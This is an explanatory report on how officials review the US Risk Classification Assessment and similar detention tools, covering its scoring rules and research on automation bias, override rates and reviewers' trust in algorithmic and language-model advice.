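# Human oversight of automated decisions and automation bias in immigration detention

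## Immigration detention, recommendation tools and the human reviewer

Immigration detention means holding a non-citizen in custody under civil powers while a government decides the person's case or arranges their removal. Officials in the United States, Britain and Australia now make some of the decisions involved with the help of software that scores a case and recommends an outcome. Governments describe this software as advisory and say that an official always makes the final decision. This safeguard works only if the official can recognise and reject a wrong recommendation.

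A US case starts with an arrest, often by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and removes non-citizens, and otherwise by Border Patrol agents or local police with delegated powers. At intake an ICE officer links the person to any earlier record in the agency's database, updates the criminal history and checks or enters the legal charges for removal. The officer then opens the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), the tool that ICE has used nationwide since January 2013. The RCA takes much of its information from the intake records and the rest from an interview, and rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the tool's rules from documents obtained under freedom of information law. It lists three possible recommendations, which are release, detention with the option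 of bond and detention without bond, and a fourth output, "supervisor to determine", which gives no recommendation. The officer records agreement or the reasons for disagreement, and an ICE supervisor makes the final decision.

An immigration judge may then review the case and set, lower or refuse bond, which is money that secures a person's release and appearance at later hearings. But the judge holds a hearing only if the law allows one and the detained person asks for it, and many people have no lawyer to help them ask. Evans and Koulish argue that the first recommendation therefore often determines the outcome. They also report that ICE does not show the RCA's output to the judge, the detained person or the person's lawyer.

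If an officer attaches a conviction to the wrong person at intake, the RCA counts it, and the supervisor may see a high rating without seeing its source. Sometimes the supervisor has no rating to review. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reported a June 2024 finding by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, that ICE had failed to complete the assessment for 33 percent of detained non-citizens.

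### Civil custody and its grounds

Criminal custody follows a criminal charge or conviction, and a prison sentence is a punishment. Immigration detention is not legally a sentence or a punishment, so the government needs another reason for it. The usual reasons, both accepted by the US Supreme Court, are flight risk (the estimated likelihood that a person will not appear for hearings or removal) and danger to the public. But by 2009, when ICE published a review of its detention system, critics inside and outside the government were saying that conditions had become indistinguishable from criminal incarceration.

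Detention also affects the case itself. Evans and Koulish cite a study by Eagly and Shafer of 1.2 million deportation cases between 2007 and 2012, in which 14 percent of detained people found a lawyer, compared with 66 percent of those who were free.

Both grounds require a prediction about one person, and the prediction can be wrong in either direction. An official may release someone who then disappears, or detain someone who would have come to every hearing. A mistaken release leaves a missed court date in the records, but a mistaken detention is much harder to find afterwards because the detained person has no chance to show that they would have come.

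According to Koulish (2017), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, US immigration officers first ask whether a statute requires detention and may weigh flight risk and public safety only if it does not. Detention required by statute is called mandatory, and other detention is called discretionary. Mandatory detention covers people with certain criminal convictions, recent entrants in fast-track removal, people who return after an earlier removal order, and some people with a final removal order who have not left. The convictions need not be serious and can include drug possession or disorderly conduct. Koulish cites the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, which found that mandatory detention accounted for 77 to 80 percent of the non-citizens in detention facilities between fiscal years 2011 and 2013.

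The risk score can have little effect on whether someone subject to mandatory detention is released. Koulish's *Using Risk to Assess the Legal Violence of Mandatory Detention* (2016) describes the case of Josue, a 19-year-old from Trinidad and Tobago who had sold a controlled substance, a nonviolent offence. He had lived with close family at the same address for at least six months, and the RCA rated him a medium risk both of flight and to public safety. ICE read the statute as requiring his detention, so a supervisor who thought him safe to release could not have released him.

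The boundary between the two kinds of detention is now in dispute. Earlier administrations typically let most people without criminal records request a bond hearing if officers had arrested them away from the border. The Trump administration reads a 1996 law as denying that hearing to people who entered illegally, however long they have lived in the country. The dispute affects tens of thousands of people, according to CBS News's *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026) reports that most appeals courts to consider the policy have found it unlawful, but the Fifth and Eighth Circuits have upheld the government's reading. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian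 who, the authorities say, entered illegally two decades ago. His lawyers say he has no criminal charges or convictions. If the government wins, a supervisor's judgement about risk will be able to affect the detention of far fewer people.

### What a recommendation tool does

A recommendation tool is software that scores a case and proposes an action, which an official then accepts or rejects. Some of these tools use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The RCA instead adds up points under rules written by ICE staff. The rules set how many points each fact gets, which totals count as low, medium or high, and which combination of ratings leads to which recommendation. Recommendations for similar people changed over the years because officials rewrote the rules.

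The DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) found that ICE had not designed the Risk Classification Assessment to improve its predictions over time. ICE headquarters did not track how many people absconded after being recommended for release, or how often judges offered bond to people whom ICE had decided to hold. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the choice and weighting of risk factors, but received no document that explained these decisions.

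So human review can fail without advanced AI, because a supervisor can approve a badly designed sum as easily as the output of a neural network. In principle the sum is easier to check, since anyone who has the rules can redo it. But the rules became public only after researchers had spent years on requests and a lawsuit. Evans and Koulish argue that supervisors didn't know what the scores meant either, because some of the "risk" levels they saw actually reflected the government's enforcement priorities.

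The RCA is the best documented of the tools now in use. In Britain the Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help caseworkers choose which cases to act on, and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) to support reviews of people who wear electronic tags. In Australia the Security Risk Assessment Tool (SRAT) rates people already in immigration detention.

### How a review can go wrong

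Human review, also called human-in-the-loop oversight, here means an official's judgement on a particular recommendation before it takes effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes it from institutional oversight, such as a public task force that examines a whole system. The ICE supervisor's decision is human review, but a bond hearing is not, because it comes later and the judge does not have the recommendation.

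An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the RCA's recommendation, such as a supervisor ordering detention when the RCA recommended release. When the output is "supervisor to determine", there is no recommendation to override. ICE told the DHS Office of Inspector General that some overrides are "not only expected, but even desirable", and it requires written reasons for them.

Frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers are attentive, because an override can also be a mistake. Suppose that a tool makes 100 recommendations, each either to detain or to release, and that 20 of them are wrong. A supervisor overrides 20, of which five were wrong and 15 were right. Fifteen of the original errors remain and the supervisor has added 15 new ones, so 30 decisions are wrong, compared with 20 if there had been no review. A more useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong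 recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Here it is five out of 20, or 25 percent, though it does not count the correct recommendations that the supervisor overrode. Calculating a catch rate for real cases requires an independent way of knowing which recommendations were wrong, and ICE headquarters was not collecting that information.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, and so to accept its errors or miss what it leaves out. Following wrong advice is an error of commission. Evans and Koulish found a flaw in the RCA that can cause this error. The tool marked people with removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders as mandatory detention cases, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention statute. A supervisor who trusts the label denies release to someone ICE may legally release. That person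 is then wrongly told, in the paperwork, that no judge can review the detention.

An error of omission happens when the reviewer misses something that the tool did not flag. DHS officials acknowledged from the start that the RCA leaves out several factors relevant to detention, including whether the person's nationality makes removal unlikely. If someone's home country refuses to take back its citizens, the RCA may still rate that person a high flight risk, and the rating would be correct under its rules. A supervisor who looks only at the rating, however carefully, will not ask whether the removal that detention is meant to secure is possible.

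A high rate of agreement does not by itself show automation bias. The recommendations may be sound, or the supervisor may have checked the file and come to the same view. Experiments can separate these explanations better than office records can, because the experimenter knows which advice was wrong.

Some reviewers show selective adherence, which means they accept recommendations that agree with their own leanings and reject those that do not. Koulish examined 592 risk assessments from ICE's Baltimore office in spring 2013 and found that supervisors usually accepted recommendations to detain but overrode most of the few recommendations to release. If they had simply deferred to the computer, they would have accepted both. The pattern fits a leaning towards detention, but it does not show whose leaning it was. Evans and Koulish found training materials with instructions to override the RCA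 where it conflicted with local detention policy, so some of the Baltimore supervisors may have been following instructions.

### Why governments wanted the tools, and a human as well

ICE adopted the RCA after the 2009 review recommended risk assessment. Officials promised more uniform decisions across field offices and a clearer basis for each one. They also said the tool would identify the people detention would harm most, such as the seriously ill and sole carers of children. Reformers hoped above all for less needless detention, since similar tools in the criminal courts had reduced the number of people in jail before trial. ICE also had a practical reason to choose carefully whom to detain. In 2015 the DHS Office of Inspector General reported more than 1.8 million people in removal proceedings and funding for 34,000 detention beds. But the United Nations refugee agency saw an early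 version of the tool and feared a "tick-box exercise" weighted towards detention.

Speed is another common reason for adopting algorithms, and Green lists lower costs and greater efficiency among governments' motives. But the inspector general found that the early RCA's questions added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview, and that with two levels of review the tool could add several hours to intake.

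ICE's stated goals for the RCA make it harder to define a wrong recommendation. The agency told the inspector general that the main goals were consistency, transparency and closer agreement between field offices and agency policy. It rejected testing the tool against immigration judges' later decisions, saying the tool was not built to predict them. The inspector general replied that ICE's measures seemed to show whether officers completed the form and whether the recommendations matched the decisions officers would have made anyway. A tool can do well on both measures and still recommend detention for people who pose little risk.

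Officials who apply general policy to individuals are supposed to treat like cases alike and also respond to the particulars of each one. Fixed rules serve the first duty better than the second, so keeping a person in charge seems to offer both the consistency of software and the judgement of an official. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they assume people can do the checking these policies require, an assumption their makers rarely tested. In his reading, most of the research suggests that people cannot do it reliably. He adds that promising human oversight can itself do harm, by making a flawed tool look acceptable and shifting the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. The specific tools whose manuals and court cases he examined came from criminal justice and child welfare, so his conclusion gives a reason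 to doubt the safeguard in immigration detention but does not measure how well it works there.

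## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Psychologists were studying excessive trust in machines well before ICE had a risk score. The early research came from aviation and from monitoring tasks, in which a person watches for problems with the help of an automated system. Users overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and also acted on its incorrect advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks. Green concludes from the same literature that an automated aid may change the kinds of errors people make without reducing the total.

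Carelessness is only part of the reason reviewers accept wrong recommendations. A supervisor may also be short of time, swayed by the first number on the page, reassured by a tool that is usually right, or worried that a release will go wrong. These causes lead to different patterns of overrides, so a detention office's records can give some clue to which applies.

### Saved effort and divided attention

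Checking a recommendation takes attention, and a reviewer's attention is limited. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010, and explained both complacency and bias as problems in how people allocate attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on language models, summarises their distinction between complacency, which is relying on automated advice, and bias, which is adopting it without independent verification. In a 2012 systematic review that dealt mainly with software that advises clinicians, Kate Goddard and colleagues documented how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. They warned that clinicians who rely too heavily on the software may adopt its wrong judgements.

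A supervisor can accept a rating with almost no work, but has to open the criminal record and compare names and dates to find a conviction that an officer attached to the wrong person. If effort is the main obstacle, supervisors should override fewer recommendations when caseloads rise or when the evidence is in a separate file. They should also accept wrong recommendations to release as readily as wrong recommendations to detain. Errors of omission should be even harder to catch, because the rating contains no clue about where to look.

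Telling supervisors to be careful may not reduce automation bias much. Green cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

### Anchoring on a score seen first

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust too little from it. A supervisor who reads "high" flight risk before opening the file may notice that the person has lived at one address for ten years and lower the rating to medium, but would have chosen low without seeing the first rating. Supervisors who anchor would therefore make small corrections. They might move a case from detention without bond to detention with bond, but would seldom order release. The office would record each correction as an override, even though many of the corrected decisions would still be wrong.

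The closest evidence Green reviews comes from simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When shown a risk assessment, judges, law students and laypeople unknowingly gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations. The score changed which considerations mattered to the decision, which goes further than anchoring on a number. In a detention case, the considerations that lose weight might include a sick child at home or a country's refusal to take back its citizens.

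### Trust after a long run of correct outputs

Reviewers can find it harder to catch a tool's errors when the tool is usually right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has checked fifty ratings and found nothing wrong has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and less reason to spend ten minutes checking it. Reviewers who trust a tool for this reason are likely to override it rarely and to catch a smaller share of its errors as it improves.

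Automated recommendations in immigration detention may seem more reliable than they are, because needless detentions rarely come to light and ICE headquarters did not track what happened after people were released.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this kind of trust in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers concentrated on the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI was wrong in these rounds, the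 chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The cadets also responded to the adviser's reputation. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. If an agency tells its staff that it has validated a tool, they may therefore override both good and bad recommendations less often.

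These results are more encouraging than most of the older work, but they come from a quick visual task and from cadets who are not yet officers. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent during practice against 52 percent for the public, although the analysis adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier AI rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because they counted every failure to switch as a rejection, and the number of rounds they analysed suggests that the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

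### Advice that comes with reasons

Language models can present their advice in fluent prose, often with sources, which gives a reviewer more to check but also more reason to believe it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, tested whether training protects people from accepting wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice given to one of the two groups. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice did significantly worse.

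Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes doctors abandon their own answer for a system's. They asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an answer and its cited sources from CORA, a system built on a language model. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with CORA's help but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

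In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6 percent). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so some of this gap may come from harder questions, on which the physicians were already less sure.

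The figure of 64.6 percent also makes reviewers look better than a catch rate from a detention office would, because it covers only physicians who were right before they saw the advice. When the only options are detention and release, a supervisor who starts out wrong already agrees with a wrong recommendation and has no reason to reject it.

CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but human review is a safeguard only if the person improves on the tool. The results reported by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The comparison is rough because the physicians' 82.6 percent also covers some other questions, but their review seems to have left the answers less accurate than CORA's own.

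In experiments by Chanda and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which limits anchoring. Detention supervisors who see the rating first lack that protection, so the experiments may understate how often they accept wrong advice.

### Diffused responsibility

When several people and a computer contribute to a decision, each person may feel that someone else is responsible for it. The intake officer can assume that the supervisor will catch any mistakes, and the supervisor can assume that the officer who did the interview has already checked for them. Green cites research in which automation weakened people's sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as the task and the interface.

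A second level of review may add little if the supervisor relies on the officer's check. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer and a supervisor each catch half of the wrong recommendations. If they check independently, together they catch three quarters. If the supervisor checks less carefully whenever the officer has agreed with the tool, the second review may add almost nothing. If diffused responsibility has this effect, supervisors should rarely override a recommendation that an officer has endorsed, whether it favors detention or release. Overrides should become more common when one named person has to answer for the result.

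### Fear of blame

If a released person harms someone, the supervisor who approved the release may face the victim and news coverage, with their name on the file. Needlessly detaining someone will probably bring the supervisor no consequences, except perhaps a lawyer's complaint. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to accept recommendations to detain and override recommendations to release. We would expect this motive to produce overrides mostly in favor of detention, a pattern we would not expect from tiredness or diffused responsibility.

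Supervisors also face pressure to accept whatever the tool recommends. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same, and going along with a recommendation can feel like inaction. If a release goes wrong, a supervisor can cite the tool's recommendation in their defence only if they followed it. This pressure conflicts with the pressure to detain when the tool recommends release and adds to it when the tool recommends detention, so overrides from detention to release should be the rarest.

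The Baltimore records are consistent with this prediction, but the training instructions on local detention policy could also explain them. The experiments with cadets and physicians do not show which explanation is right, because no participant faced public blame for a mistake. Criminal courts are a closer comparison because judges there see risk scores when making real decisions about release.

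### Judges with risk scores

American judges generally still use their own judgement when given a risk score. Green reports evidence from several jurisdictions that they frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead, which raises detention rates above what following the tool would have produced. He also cites work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, and by Alex Albright, showing that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Albright studied bail, while Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing, so only Albright's setting resembles a custody decision made before the case is over.

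Such overrides weaken the case for relying on discretion to correct a biased tool, since a judge can add a bias that the tool did not have. They do not prove that each override was wrong, because a judge may know something that the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, avoided part of this problem by studying a policy that took effect on a single day. Travis County, Texas, introduced a risk score on 14 January 2013, the same month ICE took the RCA nationwide. The Texas tool also adds up points, as Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) explained in a working paper of the same title. An officer scores the defendant's age at arrest, missed court dates, earlier time in jail, employment, housing stability and drug abuse,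 and the total puts the defendant in a low, moderate or high category. The officer often makes a recommendation too, and the judge then decides.

The county had not announced the starting date, so people booked into jail just before it should resemble those booked just after. The researchers could therefore attribute a sudden change in outcomes to the new policy. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 percent, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. They found no increase in violent crime before trial, but suggestive evidence of an increase in nonviolent crime. The changes in release and detention lasted no more than two months.

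Release rose at first but the change didn't last, which suggests that the judges neither ignored the scores nor steadily deferred to them. They may have returned to old habits or learned which recommendations to distrust, and release figures alone can't show which. Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky, which Sloan and colleagues discuss in the working paper, also found that scores changed how judges set bail, but missed court dates and pretrial crime rose there. An ICE supervisor is less able than any of these judges to resist a recommendation, because the supervisor works for the agency that wrote the tool's rules.

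### Following advice that fits one's leanings

It is hard to tell from court records why judges treat people with the same score differently. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested one explanation, selective adherence, in three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants. Participants considered a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

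That is evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human advisers. People may still give too much weight to advice of any kind, in which case replacing the RCA with a human adviser would not help the supervisor catch errors.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the advice made no significant difference. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with civil servants in the third experiment, shortly after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

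Selective adherence is a real possibility, though officials do not always show it. If it occurs in detention, supervisors will accept the same wrong rating more readily for some nationalities than for others, or override it more readily when it favours release. This could happen whether the total number of overrides is high or low.

### Whether people can do the checking

Green uses this research to test policies on human oversight. He finds that those calling for "meaningful" oversight expect reviewers to understand how the algorithm works, consider all the relevant information, and have the power to reject the recommendation. American judges already have that power, and by his reading they mostly use it badly. Making the algorithm easier to understand can make oversight worse. In some of the experiments he cites, explanations increased people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations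 were wrong, and in another, a more transparent model made people worse at detecting and correcting its errors. The physicians who gave way to convincing citations are a more recent example.

Reviewers can fall short of the third expectation because their attention is limited and drawn to whatever the score emphasises. Green's examples from policing show how serious the resulting errors can be. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, officers arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

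But Green's review describes an important exception, in which staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. These were public employees making consequential decisions under ordinary working conditions, so officials can sometimes catch bad recommendations. Green's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that permission to override does not by itself produce good overrides. An agency that relies on review has to find out how well its own staff catch errors, and it cannot do that by counting how often they disagree with the tool.

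### What an override rate can hide

A little algebra shows why. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that every case ends in either detention or release, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. Then:

Share of decisions wrong after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

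Override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first formula adds the errors the reviewer misses to the errors the reviewer creates. The second adds good overrides to bad ones. The following figures are for two imaginary offices with 1,000 cases each.

| | Office A: poor tool, weak review | Office B: good tool, alert review |
|---|---|---|
| Error share, *e* | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Catch rate, *c* | 0.10 | 0.80 |
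| Wrongful-override rate, *f* | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Errors without review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 16 |
| New errors from wrongful overrides | 16 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 196 | about 24 |
| Override rate | 3.6% | about 3.6% |

Both offices would report that their supervisors override 3.6 percent of recommendations, so an auditor who saw only that rate could not tell them apart. Yet Office A makes about eight times as many mistakes as the other office, and its review removes only four of the tool's 200 errors.

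Supervisors in Office B catch four out of five errors, yet review leaves the office with slightly more mistakes than the tool would have made alone. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that good overrides outnumber bad ones. In Office A, a catch rate above 8 percent is enough. In Office B, the catch rate would have to exceed 98 percent, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one and even a small rate of wrongful overrides can add more errors than review removes. The physicians who used CORA may have been in this position, with a tool accurate enough that their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

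The formula counts every error equally, but a government and a detained person may disagree about whether a needless month in custody is as bad as a missed hearing. A supervisor in Office B could reasonably accept a few extra errors if they were all harmless mistaken releases and the errors caught were all needless detentions. The office has to count the two kinds of error separately to make that argument.

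Override rates should be calculated separately for recommendations to detain and recommendations to release. Suppose that a tool recommends detention in 900 cases and release in 100, and that supervisors override 36 of the recommendations to release and none of the others. The overall override rate is 3.6 percent, but the supervisors have rejected more than a third of the recommendations to release. A low overall rate can make supervisors appear to defer to the tool in general when they defer only to its recommendations to detain.

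### Telling the explanations apart in detention records

Reviewers may agree with a tool because of automation bias, selective adherence, obedience to superiors or justified trust. Justified trust needs no correction. Obedience depends on how reviewers are managed, so better individual judgement would do little to change it.

Override counts should be broken down by direction, supervisor and date, but they cannot show whether a recommendation was right. To test that, an agency would need experienced reviewers to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the tool's output. These reviewers can also be wrong or share the office's leanings, so their disagreement with a recommendation is evidence of an error rather than proof. More than one explanation can apply in the same office. The table shows what each would look like if it were the main one.

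| Explanation | Pattern of overrides | What independent reviewers would find | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Few overrides in either direction, and fewer still when caseloads rise | Supervisors accepted many wrong recommendations despite contrary evidence in the file | The same supervisors decide differently when they judge similar files before seeing the recommendation |
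| Selective adherence | Overrides concentrated in one direction or on one group of people | Accepted errors mostly match the supervisor's leanings | Supervisors in the same office, with the same instructions and similar cases, differ from one another |
| Obedience to superiors | Overrides follow office policy, even when the facts of a case point the other way | Errors follow the policy, whether the supervisor accepted or overrode the tool | Supervisors change course together soon after a new instruction, with no change in the cases or the tool |
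| Justified trust | Few overrides, most of them correct | The tool made few errors, and supervisors caught many of those | Supervisors' agreement falls when the tool's accuracy falls |

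## How the US Risk Classification Assessment produces a recommendation

Until May 2018, nobody outside the government could work out why the RCA had rated someone a medium or high risk. Evans and Koulish date the first requests for RCA records to 2011. DHS responded with printouts of a page or two per person, which showed the ratings but not how they were calculated. In autumn 2014 the two researchers and three colleagues filed five more requests. DHS replied that it had no records of the scoring rules or the rules on mandatory detention. The group sued in 2016 and settled on 19 January 2017. DHS eventually released more than 1,700 pages, which Evans and Koulish have put in a public repository at Duke University with ICE's training course and a spreadsheet of the RCA's scoring points and how they changed.

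The documents cover the version that ICE introduced in July 2012 and its major revisions of January 2014 and February 2015. ICE has changed the rules at least once since then, in 2017, when it stopped the tool from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* examines that change.

### What the databases supply and what the officer enters

Much of the assessment form is already filled in when the officer opens it. The officer works through special vulnerabilities, mandatory detention, public safety and flight risk, in that order. The software then combines the results into a recommendation.

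| Part of the RCA | Filled in from databases | Entered by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Special vulnerabilities | Nothing | Answers to interview questions, observations, and any medical papers the person carries |
| Mandatory detention | Removal charges, type of case, earlier removal orders | Nothing, if the intake record is complete |
| Public safety | Criminal charges and convictions | Open warrants, earlier escapes or breaches of supervision, gang affiliation |
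| Flight risk | Earlier departures, case status, immigration violations, drug record | Home, family, work, property, schooling, lawyer, identity documents |

The automatic entries still depend on people. When Border Patrol or local police make the arrest, their officers do much of the intake and charging, and the ICE officer reviews their paperwork and adds missing information. A mistake by the arresting officers can therefore affect the score, even if they never use the RCA.

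### Special vulnerabilities and mandatory detention

The officer first looks for reasons detention would do the person unusual harm. ICE's list includes serious illness, disability, pregnancy, sole care of a child, danger because of sexual orientation or gender identity, and past torture or trafficking. Pop-up windows suggest questions for most of these, such as whether the person has been in hospital in the past six months, but none about persecution. Torture survivors may have to disclose what happened to an officer of the agency detaining them, and Evans and Koulish found no training in how to draw out such answers and no instruction to hold the interview in private.

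In the first version, a recorded vulnerability ruled out a recommendation to detain, except for people with mandatory detention charges or those who had returned after an earlier removal. Vulnerable people with two low risk ratings got a recommendation of release, and the others got "supervisor to determine". If the officer missed a vulnerability, the supervisor saw a case with none recorded.

The software then checks the removal charges, the legal grounds on which the government says the person must leave, to determine whether detention is mandatory. It does not check criminal convictions at this point, so if a conviction would trigger mandatory detention but nobody has entered the matching removal charge, the RCA treats the case as discretionary. If the charge has been entered, the RCA recommends detention without bond regardless of the risk ratings. ICE's training course includes the example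 of a person with a drug possession conviction who is a low risk to public safety but subject to mandatory detention. In 2013 ICE extended the automatic recommendation to everyone in expedited removal, the fast-track procedure.

If someone had never left the country despite a removal order more than 90 days old, the RCA also recorded whether removal was likely in the foreseeable future, using entries such as a foreign government's refusal to issue a travel document. But the recommendation depended only on vulnerabilities and the two risk ratings, so the RCA could recommend detaining someone for removal even when it had recorded that removal was unlikely.

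### Public safety points

The public safety score starts with the charge or conviction that brought the person to ICE's attention. ICE sorted offences into four levels of severity. The examples here come from the first version.

| Severity | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | Most traffic offences, drug possession, prostitution |
| Moderate | 4 | Illegal entry, petty larceny, assault, drug trafficking |
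| High | 6 | Robbery, burglary, sexual assault, arson |
| Highest | 7 | Intentional homicide, kidnapping, rape |

Drink-driving and domestic violence were low-severity offences on this scale, but ICE also made them "special public safety factors", and a charge for either scored 7 even without a conviction. The RCA counted pending and dropped charges but not dismissed ones, and the released documents do not explain how an officer should tell a dropped charge from a dismissed one.

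The software then adds points for the rest of the record, using each charge or conviction only once. One further drink-driving or domestic violence charge adds 7 points, and two or more add 11. The most serious remaining conviction adds points based on its severity and age. A moderate offence adds 4 points in the first five years but only 1 after fifteen, while the points for a high-severity offence fall only from 6 to 5. Any other convictions add at most 4 points in total, and two or more remaining charges for violent crimes add at most 5.

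The officer's own entries can matter as much as the criminal record. An open warrant for a violent crime adds 5 points, an escape from a secure facility adds 7, and gang affiliation adds 7 in the first version. An officer could record gang affiliation based on an untested informant's claim. In one training scenario, a man was close to a gang in his teens but later distanced himself to support his siblings. Under the manual, officers should score him as affiliated, which gives him the same points as an active member.

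In the first version, a total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium and 12 to 53 high. Three traffic offences within five years were enough for a medium rating.

### Flight risk points

Most of the flight risk score comes from the interview. Positive points raise the risk and negative points lower it. (One sentence in the article by Evans and Koulish reverses the signs, but its tables and thresholds consistently work this way.) These were the points in the first version:

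| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Final removal order with no appeal pending | +5 |
| Three or more earlier voluntary returns or departures | +5 |
| One or two earlier voluntary returns or departures | +2 |
| No stable address | +2 |
| No established family or community support | +2 |
| Current drug use | +2 |
| History of drug use | +1 |
| Fled or avoided removal after a final order, broke bond, breached immigration supervision, had it revoked, or walked away from a non-secure facility or supervision programme | +1 for each |
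| False identity documents | +1 for each false name, up to +2 |
| US citizen spouse or child | −2 |
| Military service by the person or a spouse | −2 |
| Application for an immigration benefit pending | −2 |
| Other family in the local community, if no US citizen spouse or child | −1 |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 |
| Valid government identification | −1 |
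| Work authorisation, a lawyer, property, or enrolment in school or training | −1 for each |
| Removal order under appeal | −1 |

A total of −5 or lower meant a low flight risk, −4 to +1 a medium risk, and +2 or higher a high risk. Low ratings were hard to get. For example, a woman might have valid identification and have lived at one address for ten years with her husband and children, none of them US citizens. She would lose one point each for living with her family, having family nearby, her address and her identification, which makes her a medium risk at −4.

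### From two ratings to a recommendation

The 2014 and 2015 revisions changed the points, the thresholds and the way the ratings combined, partly to bring recommendations closer to what supervisors were already deciding. The thresholds moved as follows:

| Rating | First version | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low public safety risk | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Medium public safety risk | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
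| High public safety risk | 12 to 53 | 9 to 53 | 9 to 53 |
| Low flight risk | −5 or lower | −2 or lower | 1 or lower |
| Medium flight risk | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| High flight risk | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 9 or higher |

The next table gives the output for each pair of ratings when the person has no special vulnerability, removal order or mandatory detention charge. "Bond" means detention with the option of bond, and "no bond" means detention without that option.

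| Public safety risk | Flight risk | First version | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
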